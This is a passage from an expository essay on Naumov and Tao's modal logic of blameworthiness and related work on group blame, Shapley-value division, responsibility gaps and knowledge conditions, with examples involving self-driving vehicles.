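Now suppose that ω contains φ but not B_C φ. Naumov and Tao's key lemma is that C then has no strategy to prevent φ. That is, whatever the members of C veto, φ is still true in some play where they cast those vetoes.

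To prove it, Naumov and Tao fix one veto for each member of C. They then collect φ together with every statement that is necessary according to ω₀ and the negation of every statement that some group within C successfully vetoes. If this collection is consistent, it is part of some outcome, and φ is true there.

If the collection is inconsistent, then φ implies, in every play, that at least one of finitely many vetoed statements χ₁, …, χₙ is true. Each agent casts only one veto, so the groups that vetoed different statements have no members in common. We can therefore apply Joint Responsibility repeatedly to show that the union of these groups is blamable for "χ₁ or … or χₙ" whenever that disjunction is true. By Monotonicity, so is C, and by Blame for Cause, C is blamable for φ whenever φ is true. But ω contains φ, so it must also contain B_C φ, which contradicts the assumption.

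The agents outside C still need actions, so Naumov and Tao have them all veto ⊥. Any group that includes an outsider can then agree only on vetoing ⊥, which rules nothing out because ⊥ is false in every outcome. The new outcome is therefore a possible result of these actions.

The None to Blame axiom is also necessary. The empty coalition has no members who could fail to cast a veto, so it casts every veto in every play. If it were blamable for φ, its veto would make φ false in every play, but a coalition can be blamed for φ only when φ is true.

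The final theorem is *strong completeness*. If φ does not follow from a set of statements X, then there is a game with a play in which everything in X is true and φ is false. To prove this, Naumov and Tao extend X and ¬φ to a maximal consistent set, use it as ω₀, and have every agent veto ⊥. This makes ω₀ a possible outcome. By the truth lemma, every statement in ω₀ is true in the play with that outcome, including ¬φ and everything in X. The theorem is "strong" because X can be any set of statements, even an infinite one. Ordinary completeness is the case in which X is empty.

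The canonical game has infinitely many actions, so the proof does not give a procedure for testing whether a statement is a theorem. Naumov and Tao give no result on whether such a procedure exists (decidability) or how much computation it would take. Pauly proved in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* that testing whether a statement of his own logic can be true is PSPACE-complete. Such a problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

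### The extra axiom for games that always have an outcome

Vetoes can also end the canonical game without an outcome. If ω₀ allows C to be blamable for ⊤ and every member of C vetoes ⊤, no outcome is possible, because every maximal consistent set contains ⊤. Naumov and Tao's definition of a game permits this. In the AAAI version, they give the extra axiom ¬B_C ⊤, which would rule it out.

The 2018 preprint gives the extra axiom as ¬B_C ⊥, which must be a misprint, because the Truth axiom already implies that nobody is blamable for a contradiction. Naumov and Tao's later system with knowledge, in which every combination of actions does have an outcome, includes ¬B_C ⊤ under the name "Blamelessness of Truth".

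### Translating between blame and ability

The definition of blame makes B_C φ equivalent to φ ∧ S_C ¬φ, which means that φ is true and C could have ensured that it was false. Conversely, S_C ψ ("C can ensure ψ") is equivalent to N ψ ∨ N̄ B_C ¬ψ, although Naumov and Tao do not give this translation.

To see why, suppose that C can ensure ψ. If ψ is true in every play, N ψ holds. Otherwise, ¬ψ is true in some play. C had a strategy to prevent it, so C is blamable for ¬ψ in that play, and N̄ B_C ¬ψ holds. Conversely, if N ψ holds, any strategy ensures ψ. If N̄ B_C ¬ψ holds, C has a strategy to prevent ¬ψ, and that strategy ensures ψ.

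N can also be translated, because N φ is equivalent to S_∅ φ. The empty coalition can ensure exactly what happens in every play. Li and Ju define necessity through the empty coalition in much the same way.

A language with N and blame can therefore express exactly the same things about these games as a language with ability alone. The new element is that Naumov and Tao evaluate statements in plays, after everyone has acted, while Pauly evaluates them in states, before the agents act. In Pauly's logic, "φ, and C can ensure ¬φ" means that φ is true now and C can make it false next, which is not blame. Naumov and Yew (2021) similarly write in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* that blame is a property of a transition between states.

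Naumov and Yew also describe a difference that neither language can express. They call it a dilemma when an agent has to choose between killing Alice and killing Bob, but not when the agent can also leave the choice of victim to chance, because the agent can then avoid choosing. The third option does not enable the agent to ensure anything new, so adding it does not change which statements about blame or ability are true.

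The translation also helps explain Naumov and Tao's remark that letting the same actions lead to different outcomes results in fewer axioms. In Pauly's games, the agents' actions together determine the outcome, so all the agents together can ensure anything that is possible. They are therefore jointly blamable for every true statement that could have been false, and a logic of blame for such games would need a further axiom to prove this. The claim can fail when the same actions can lead to different outcomes, so Naumov and Tao's system omits that axiom. For example, if a coin lands heads and nobody could influence it, no coalition is blamable for the result.

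### Security games and the failure of Fairness

Fairness may fail if one agent can observe another's choice before acting. Naumov and Tao (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Security Games*, study games in which an attacker learns a defender's strategy and then responds. In their main example, a defender divides patrol time between two airport terminals. The attacker knows the division, but not where the defender will be at the moment of the attack. The attacker's payoff depends on the number of people killed and the cost of the attack. Its expected values, calculated from the figures in the paper, are as follows:

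| Defender's time at Terminal 1 | Attack on Terminal 1 | Attack on Terminal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53 | 86 |
| 50% | 98 | 60 |
| 25% | 143 | 34 |

The attacker can be blamable for a statement in one play and not in another, even though it is true in both. If the defender divides the time equally and the attacker chooses Terminal 2, the payoff is 60. The attacker is blamable for the payoff being below 98, because attacking Terminal 1 would have brought 98. If the defender spends 75 per cent of the time at Terminal 1, the payoff is below 98 whichever terminal the attacker chooses, so the attacker is not blamable.

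Naumov and Tao prove that Fairness fails for the attacker but holds for the defender, who must choose without knowing the attacker's response. Two of their axioms for the attacker would fail in strategic games. One is that an attacker blamable for "φ and ψ" is blamable for φ or for ψ.

Naumov and Tao also find that the defender's blame can be defined using only the attacker's blame and N. The defender is blamable for φ if φ is true and, in some play, φ is false and the attacker is not blamable for ¬φ. In that play, the defender chose a strategy that left the attacker no way to make φ true. They state that no such definition is possible in strategic games.

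## Blaming groups and artificial agents

### Bystanders and minimal groups

By the Monotonicity axiom, a coalition is blamable for whatever any part of it is blamable for. Suppose the game of the Muscoy shooting also includes a neighbour who slept through the whole morning. If the grandfather is blamable for the girl's death, so is the coalition of the grandfather and the neighbour. The coalition of all agents is therefore blamable whenever anyone is.

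The axiom does not imply that every member of a blamable coalition is individually blamable. The neighbour could not have kept the girl alive on his own, so he is not blamable. Still, calling a coalition blamable is not very informative if every group that includes the culprit is blamable too.

Naumov and Tao defend their choice by appealing to ordinary English. They quote a Fox News headline, "Millennials being blamed for decline of American cheese", and point out that some millennials may still like the cheese. The headline shows that people blame groups with innocent members, but not that they would add outsiders to the group they blame. For example, nobody who accepts the headline would also blame the larger group of millennials and their grandparents.

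The alternative is to blame a coalition only if it is *minimal*, meaning that no smaller part of it could have prevented the outcome. This condition is part of Bulling and Dastani's weak responsibility. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call this the standard approach and credit it to Naumov and Tao's 2020 article, *An Epistemic Logic of Blameworthiness*. In the article's 2018 preprint, *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov and Tao reject minimality and repeat the cheese headline. In the published version, they require it, call it natural in many settings, including the law, and mention that their first version did not require it.

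*Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019), from about the same time, also leaves out the minimality requirement. It lists four ways to define minimality for a more complicated kind of blame and shows that its basic operator can express all four. The definition is simpler with the original operator, where C is minimally blamable for φ if B_C φ is true and B_E φ is false for every smaller part E of C. If there are finitely many agents, C is blamable in the original sense exactly when some part of C is minimally blamable. Each version can therefore be defined from the other, and the dispute is only about which coalitions should be called "blamable".

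### Dividing the blame

Minimality doesn't always narrow down who is to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least 10 of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, so they all do, and the fish die. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, no single fisherman is blamable, because none could guarantee the fish's survival by holding back. A coalition can guarantee it only if it leaves out at most nine fishermen, so it needs at least 91 members. About 1.9 trillion coalitions have exactly 91 members. All of these are minimal, and every fisherman belongs to most of them.

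Friedenberg and Halpern extend Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blame to groups by considering how a group's members could have coordinated, rather than what one individual could have done differently. For example, if no two fishermen spoke the same language, coordinating would be so difficult that even the whole group would bear little blame. Group blame is also monotonic in their account.

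To divide the blame, they use the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. Imagine that the members join the group one at a time. Each newcomer takes on the amount by which his arrival raises the group's blame. His Shapley value is the average of this amount over all the orders in which the members could join. A theorem from 1985 shows that no other rule meets these three conditions:

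- The shares add up to the blame of the whole group.
- Renaming the agents does not change their shares.
- If an agent adds at least as much to the blame of every group in one scenario as in another, his share is at least as large in the first.

If we apply this rule to Naumov and Tao's all-or-nothing blame, each fisherman gets one hundredth of the blame. The sleeping neighbour gets none, despite Monotonicity, because adding him to a group never increases its blame. But Ann and Bob, the two rescuers, get half each, even though Ann pulled and Bob did not.

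Friedenberg and Halpern's own measure is more sensitive to what people did. In their example, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven and fails. One member who voted no believed that each of the other six had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points by applying pressure, at a cost. Given her beliefs, the committee's degree of blame is about 0.390 and her share is 0.073. A colleague with the same beliefs who voted yes has a share of only 0.022. Her share is not zero because she too could have put pressure on the others.

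Some philosophers doubt that group blame can be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who compared a group to a stew whose flavour comes from how its ingredients combine, so that no ingredient accounts for a definite share of the flavour. They acknowledge that Cooper would probably reject the first condition.

### The factories and the responsibility gap

Jiang and Naumov look for individuals to hold responsible. In an example that they adapt from Halpern, two factories stand on a river, and 15 kg of pollutant is enough to kill the fish. Both factories dump everything they have, and the fish die. Who is responsible depends on how much each had in stock:

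| Factory A | Factory B | Could A alone have saved the fish? | Could B alone have saved the fish? | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 10 kg | yes | no | A |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | yes | yes | A and B |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | no | no | neither |

If both factories double their stocks from 10 kg to 20 kg, each can kill the fish by itself. Each then escapes individual responsibility because the other's waste would have killed the fish anyway. The two together are still blamable as a coalition.

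Jiang and Naumov define the *responsibility gap* as the set of combinations of actions that break a given rule without any single agent being responsible. In this example, the rule is that the fish must not die. With 20 kg each, the gap contains all three combinations in which at least one factory dumps. Factory A is not responsible even if it dumps alone, because B might have dumped too.

The gap shrinks if the factories decide in turn. Suppose A decides first and B sees what A has done. If A does not dump, B can guarantee that the fish live, so B is responsible if it dumps. Only the two combinations in which A dumps remain in the gap. According to Jiang and Naumov, give-way signs serve the same purpose by settling who must decide first at a junction and so who is responsible for a crash.

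The order in which people choose can also affect how many of them are responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* gives the example of a dance team of one woman and two men, who each choose a red, white or blue costume. The judges will disqualify them unless the woman matches at least one of the men. If they choose independently and all pick different colours, nobody is responsible. If the woman chooses first, either man could match her, so both are responsible for a disqualification. If she chooses last, she alone is responsible, because she can always match one of them.

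### When someone is always responsible

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) ask which procedures have no gap. They study yes-or-no decisions that agents make in one or more steps. An agent is a *dictator* at a step if the agent can guarantee either outcome from there on. A procedure is an *elected dictatorship* if every possible course of the decision passes through a step at which some agent, not necessarily the same one each time, is a dictator. Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone knows all the earlier choices, a procedure has no gap exactly when it is an elected dictatorship.

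In one example, a dean can either decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can settle the vote alone. The dean is responsible for the committee's decision either way, because she could have decided the opposite herself. In general, a dictator could always have guaranteed the opposite of what happened, so an elected dictatorship has no responsibility gap.

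The other half of the theorem, that a procedure with no gap must have a dictator, is less obvious. Suppose a procedure has no gap, and consider the first step at which some agent can guarantee an outcome, say yes. If she cannot also guarantee no, the decision can continue so that she keeps the power to guarantee yes and never gains the power to guarantee no. Nobody else can guarantee no while she can guarantee yes, so the decision can end in a yes that nobody was ever able to prevent, which would be a gap. She must therefore be able to guarantee no as well, which makes her a dictator.

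This result ties accountability to dictatorship only under Naumov and Tao's demanding definition, which requires someone to be responsible for every outcome, good or bad. When each factory has 10 kg, someone is always responsible if the fish die. But if both factories hold back, nobody is responsible for the fish living, because neither factory could have killed them alone. Jiang and Naumov count only broken rules, so they find no responsibility gap in this case, and no dictator is needed. Naumov and Tao also show that their theorem fails once "maybe" is added as a third possible result.

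Jiang and Naumov address the remaining gaps with *higher-order responsibility*, an idea from *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*. When the factories have 20 kg each and A dumps first, nobody is responsible for the dead fish. But A could have avoided the gap by holding back, since B would then have been responsible for any deaths. A is therefore *second-order* responsible, meaning that it is responsible for nobody being responsible for the dead fish.

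When three such factories decide in turn, there may be nobody responsible even at the second order. If A dumps, B can no longer close the gap, and A could not have closed it alone because B might have dumped. But A could have guaranteed that someone would be responsible at the first or second order, so A is third-order responsible.

Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once, in turn, and it is possible to keep the rule, then whenever they break it, at least one of them is responsible at some order up to n. The argument starts from a combination of actions that keeps the rule. If only the last agent departs from this combination, he could have kept the rule, so he is responsible. If the last two depart from it, the earlier one could have followed it, and the last agent would then have had to keep the rule or be responsible for breaking it. So someone is responsible at the first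 or second order. The same reasoning works back to the first agent.

It is doubtful that second-order responsibility counts as blame for the deaths of the fish. An agent is second-order responsible if it is blamable for the longer statement "the fish died and no single agent is blamable for it". The added clause makes A blamable even though A had no power to guarantee that the fish would live. Higher-order responsibility also doesn't help in the one-shot games of the 2019 paper. By the Fairness axiom, an agent blamable for the deaths in one play is blamable in every play in which the fish die. So if the fish die in some play and no single agent is blamable, then no single agent is blamable in any play in which they die. The longer statement is therefore true in exactly the same plays as "the fish died", and no agent can prevent it.

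Gaps also arise because Naumov and Tao's definition blames a group only if it had a strategy guaranteed to prevent the outcome. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) replaces this guarantee with probabilities. Suppose two autonomous vehicles approach a snowy junction and will crash unless at least one of them stops. If they brake, the first has a 20 per cent chance of failing to stop and the second has a 60 per cent chance. Neither brakes, and they crash. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, not even the pair is blamable, because they might still have crashed if both had braked.

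Mu and Najib instead calculate how likely a crash would have been if some of the vehicles had acted as they did and the rest had done their best to avoid it. The probability is 0.12 if both brake, 0.6 if only the second brakes, 0.2 if only the first brakes, and 1 if neither does. The Shapley value then gives the first vehicle

½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64

and the second

½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24.

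The first vehicle gets the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work. The shares add up to 0.88, which leaves out the 0.12 that the vehicles could not have avoided. Mu and Najib state that they do not aim to formalise moral responsibility, though they hope their approach can contribute to doing so.

### Programs as agents

The 2019 paper contains no example with an artificial agent, but its definition of blameworthiness applies to one without change. The definition depends only on actions and power, not on intention, understanding or moral standing, so a program can be blameworthy under it just as a person can.

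The logic in "Blameworthiness in Strategic Games" takes the list of agents as given and has no test for what belongs on it, so a coin can be blamed if the modeller lists it as an agent with the actions "heads" and "tails".

Whether a machine belongs on such a list is a separate debate, in which the term "responsibility gap" has a different meaning. Naumov and Tao distinguish the two meanings. In that debate, a gap arises when the one who would normally be responsible lacks moral agency, as children, animals and many AI systems may. Suppose a self-driving car was the only agent that could have prevented a crash. Under the logic's definition, the car is responsible, so there is no gap. Someone who believes that machines cannot bear blame will still find a gap of the other kind, which theorems about elected dictatorships cannot close.

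In a footnote, *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* suggests that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. This policy may be sensible, but it doesn't follow from the definition, under which a manufacturer is blameworthy only if it is an agent in the game and had a strategy to prevent the harm.

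### What the agent knew

Artificial agents do appear in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, where Naumov and Tao revise the definition. In one example, a self-driving truck should give way to a car at a junction, but its brakes have failed. It flashes its lights and broadcasts its speed by radio. The car's driver sees the lights but has no receiver, so she cannot tell how fast the truck is moving. If it is moving fast, she can avoid it only by slowing down, and if slowly, only by speeding up. The truck is moving slowly, she slows down, and they collide.

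Under the 2019 definition, the driver is blamable because speeding up would have prevented the collision. Naumov and Tao think a court would be unlikely to hold her responsible, since she had no guilty mind. They therefore require that the coalition *knew* a strategy to prevent the outcome. A game now has a set of initial states, such as "fast truck" and "slow truck", and specifies which of them each agent can tell apart. A coalition can tell two states apart if at least one member can. For B_C φ to be true, φ must be true, as before, and C must have a single strategy that prevents φ in every initial state that C cannot tell apart from the actual one.

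The driver cannot tell whether the truck is fast or slow, and no single action avoids a collision in both cases, so she is not blamable. In the 2020 article, Naumov and Tao describe a coalition in her position as responsible but not blamable. A self-driving car that receives the truck's speed by radio can tell the two cases apart, so it is blamable if it slows down and the vehicles collide.

The knowledge condition requires an agent to have the relevant information, but not to understand how to use it. The car counts as knowing the strategy because it receives a different message in each state, and it would be just as blamable if its software could not work out what to do with the message. Likewise, a person who has all the relevant facts counts as knowing how to act, even if they could never have calculated the right action in time.

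For coalitions, the condition applies to the members' pooled knowledge. In another example from the 2020 article, a self-driving car with failed brakes and a self-driving truck are about to meet at a junction. Each can measure the speed of a vehicle that the other cannot see. They need both measurements to cross safely, so neither is blamable alone for a collision, but the pair is. These two vehicles can talk by radio, but the definition does not require this, so a pair with no way of sharing what they knew would also be blamable.

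A harder case is an agent that avoids learning what it should know. Suppose the self-driving car has a working receiver but switches it off before reaching the junction. If the game starts at the junction, the car is in the same position as the human driver and is not blamable. An agent could therefore escape blame by avoiding information.

One remedy is to start the game earlier. In their 2025 paper on gaps, Naumov and Tao hold an agent responsible if, at *any* step, it knew how to bring about the opposite result. They don't discuss deliberate ignorance, but their definition covers it. Before the car switched off its receiver, it had a plan that was certain to prevent the collision, which was to listen and then do whatever the truck's speed required, so it is responsible. But this works only if the modeller includes the earlier step and the agent knew then that listening would be enough.

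The law often goes further and considers what someone should have known. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* concerns the killing of Tatiana Tarasoff in California in 1969 by Prosenjit Poddar, who had told a doctor at a university clinic less than two months earlier that he planned to murder her. Her parents could have saved her by taking her away that October, but they did not know when he would attack, while the university could estimate the time. Naumov and Tao write B_C^D φ for "φ is true and C knew how D could have prevented it". By this definition, the university can be blamed for not warning the parents. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists have a duty to protect the intended victim if they determine that a patient is dangerous, or if by the standards of their profession they should determine it. Naumov and Tao's operator covers only therapists who do determine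 that the patient is dangerous.

Friedenberg and Halpern allow for the second kind by letting the user of their definition choose whose beliefs to apply. A drunk driver may believe that it is safe to drive, but we can judge him by the beliefs he ought to have had. A modeller could do the same in Naumov and Tao's logic by specifying which states a reasonable agent would have told apart. This works well enough for the drunk driver, who chose to drink. But if a manufacturer never fitted a self-driving car with a receiver, the car counts as blameworthy under the same method for the manufacturer's decision.
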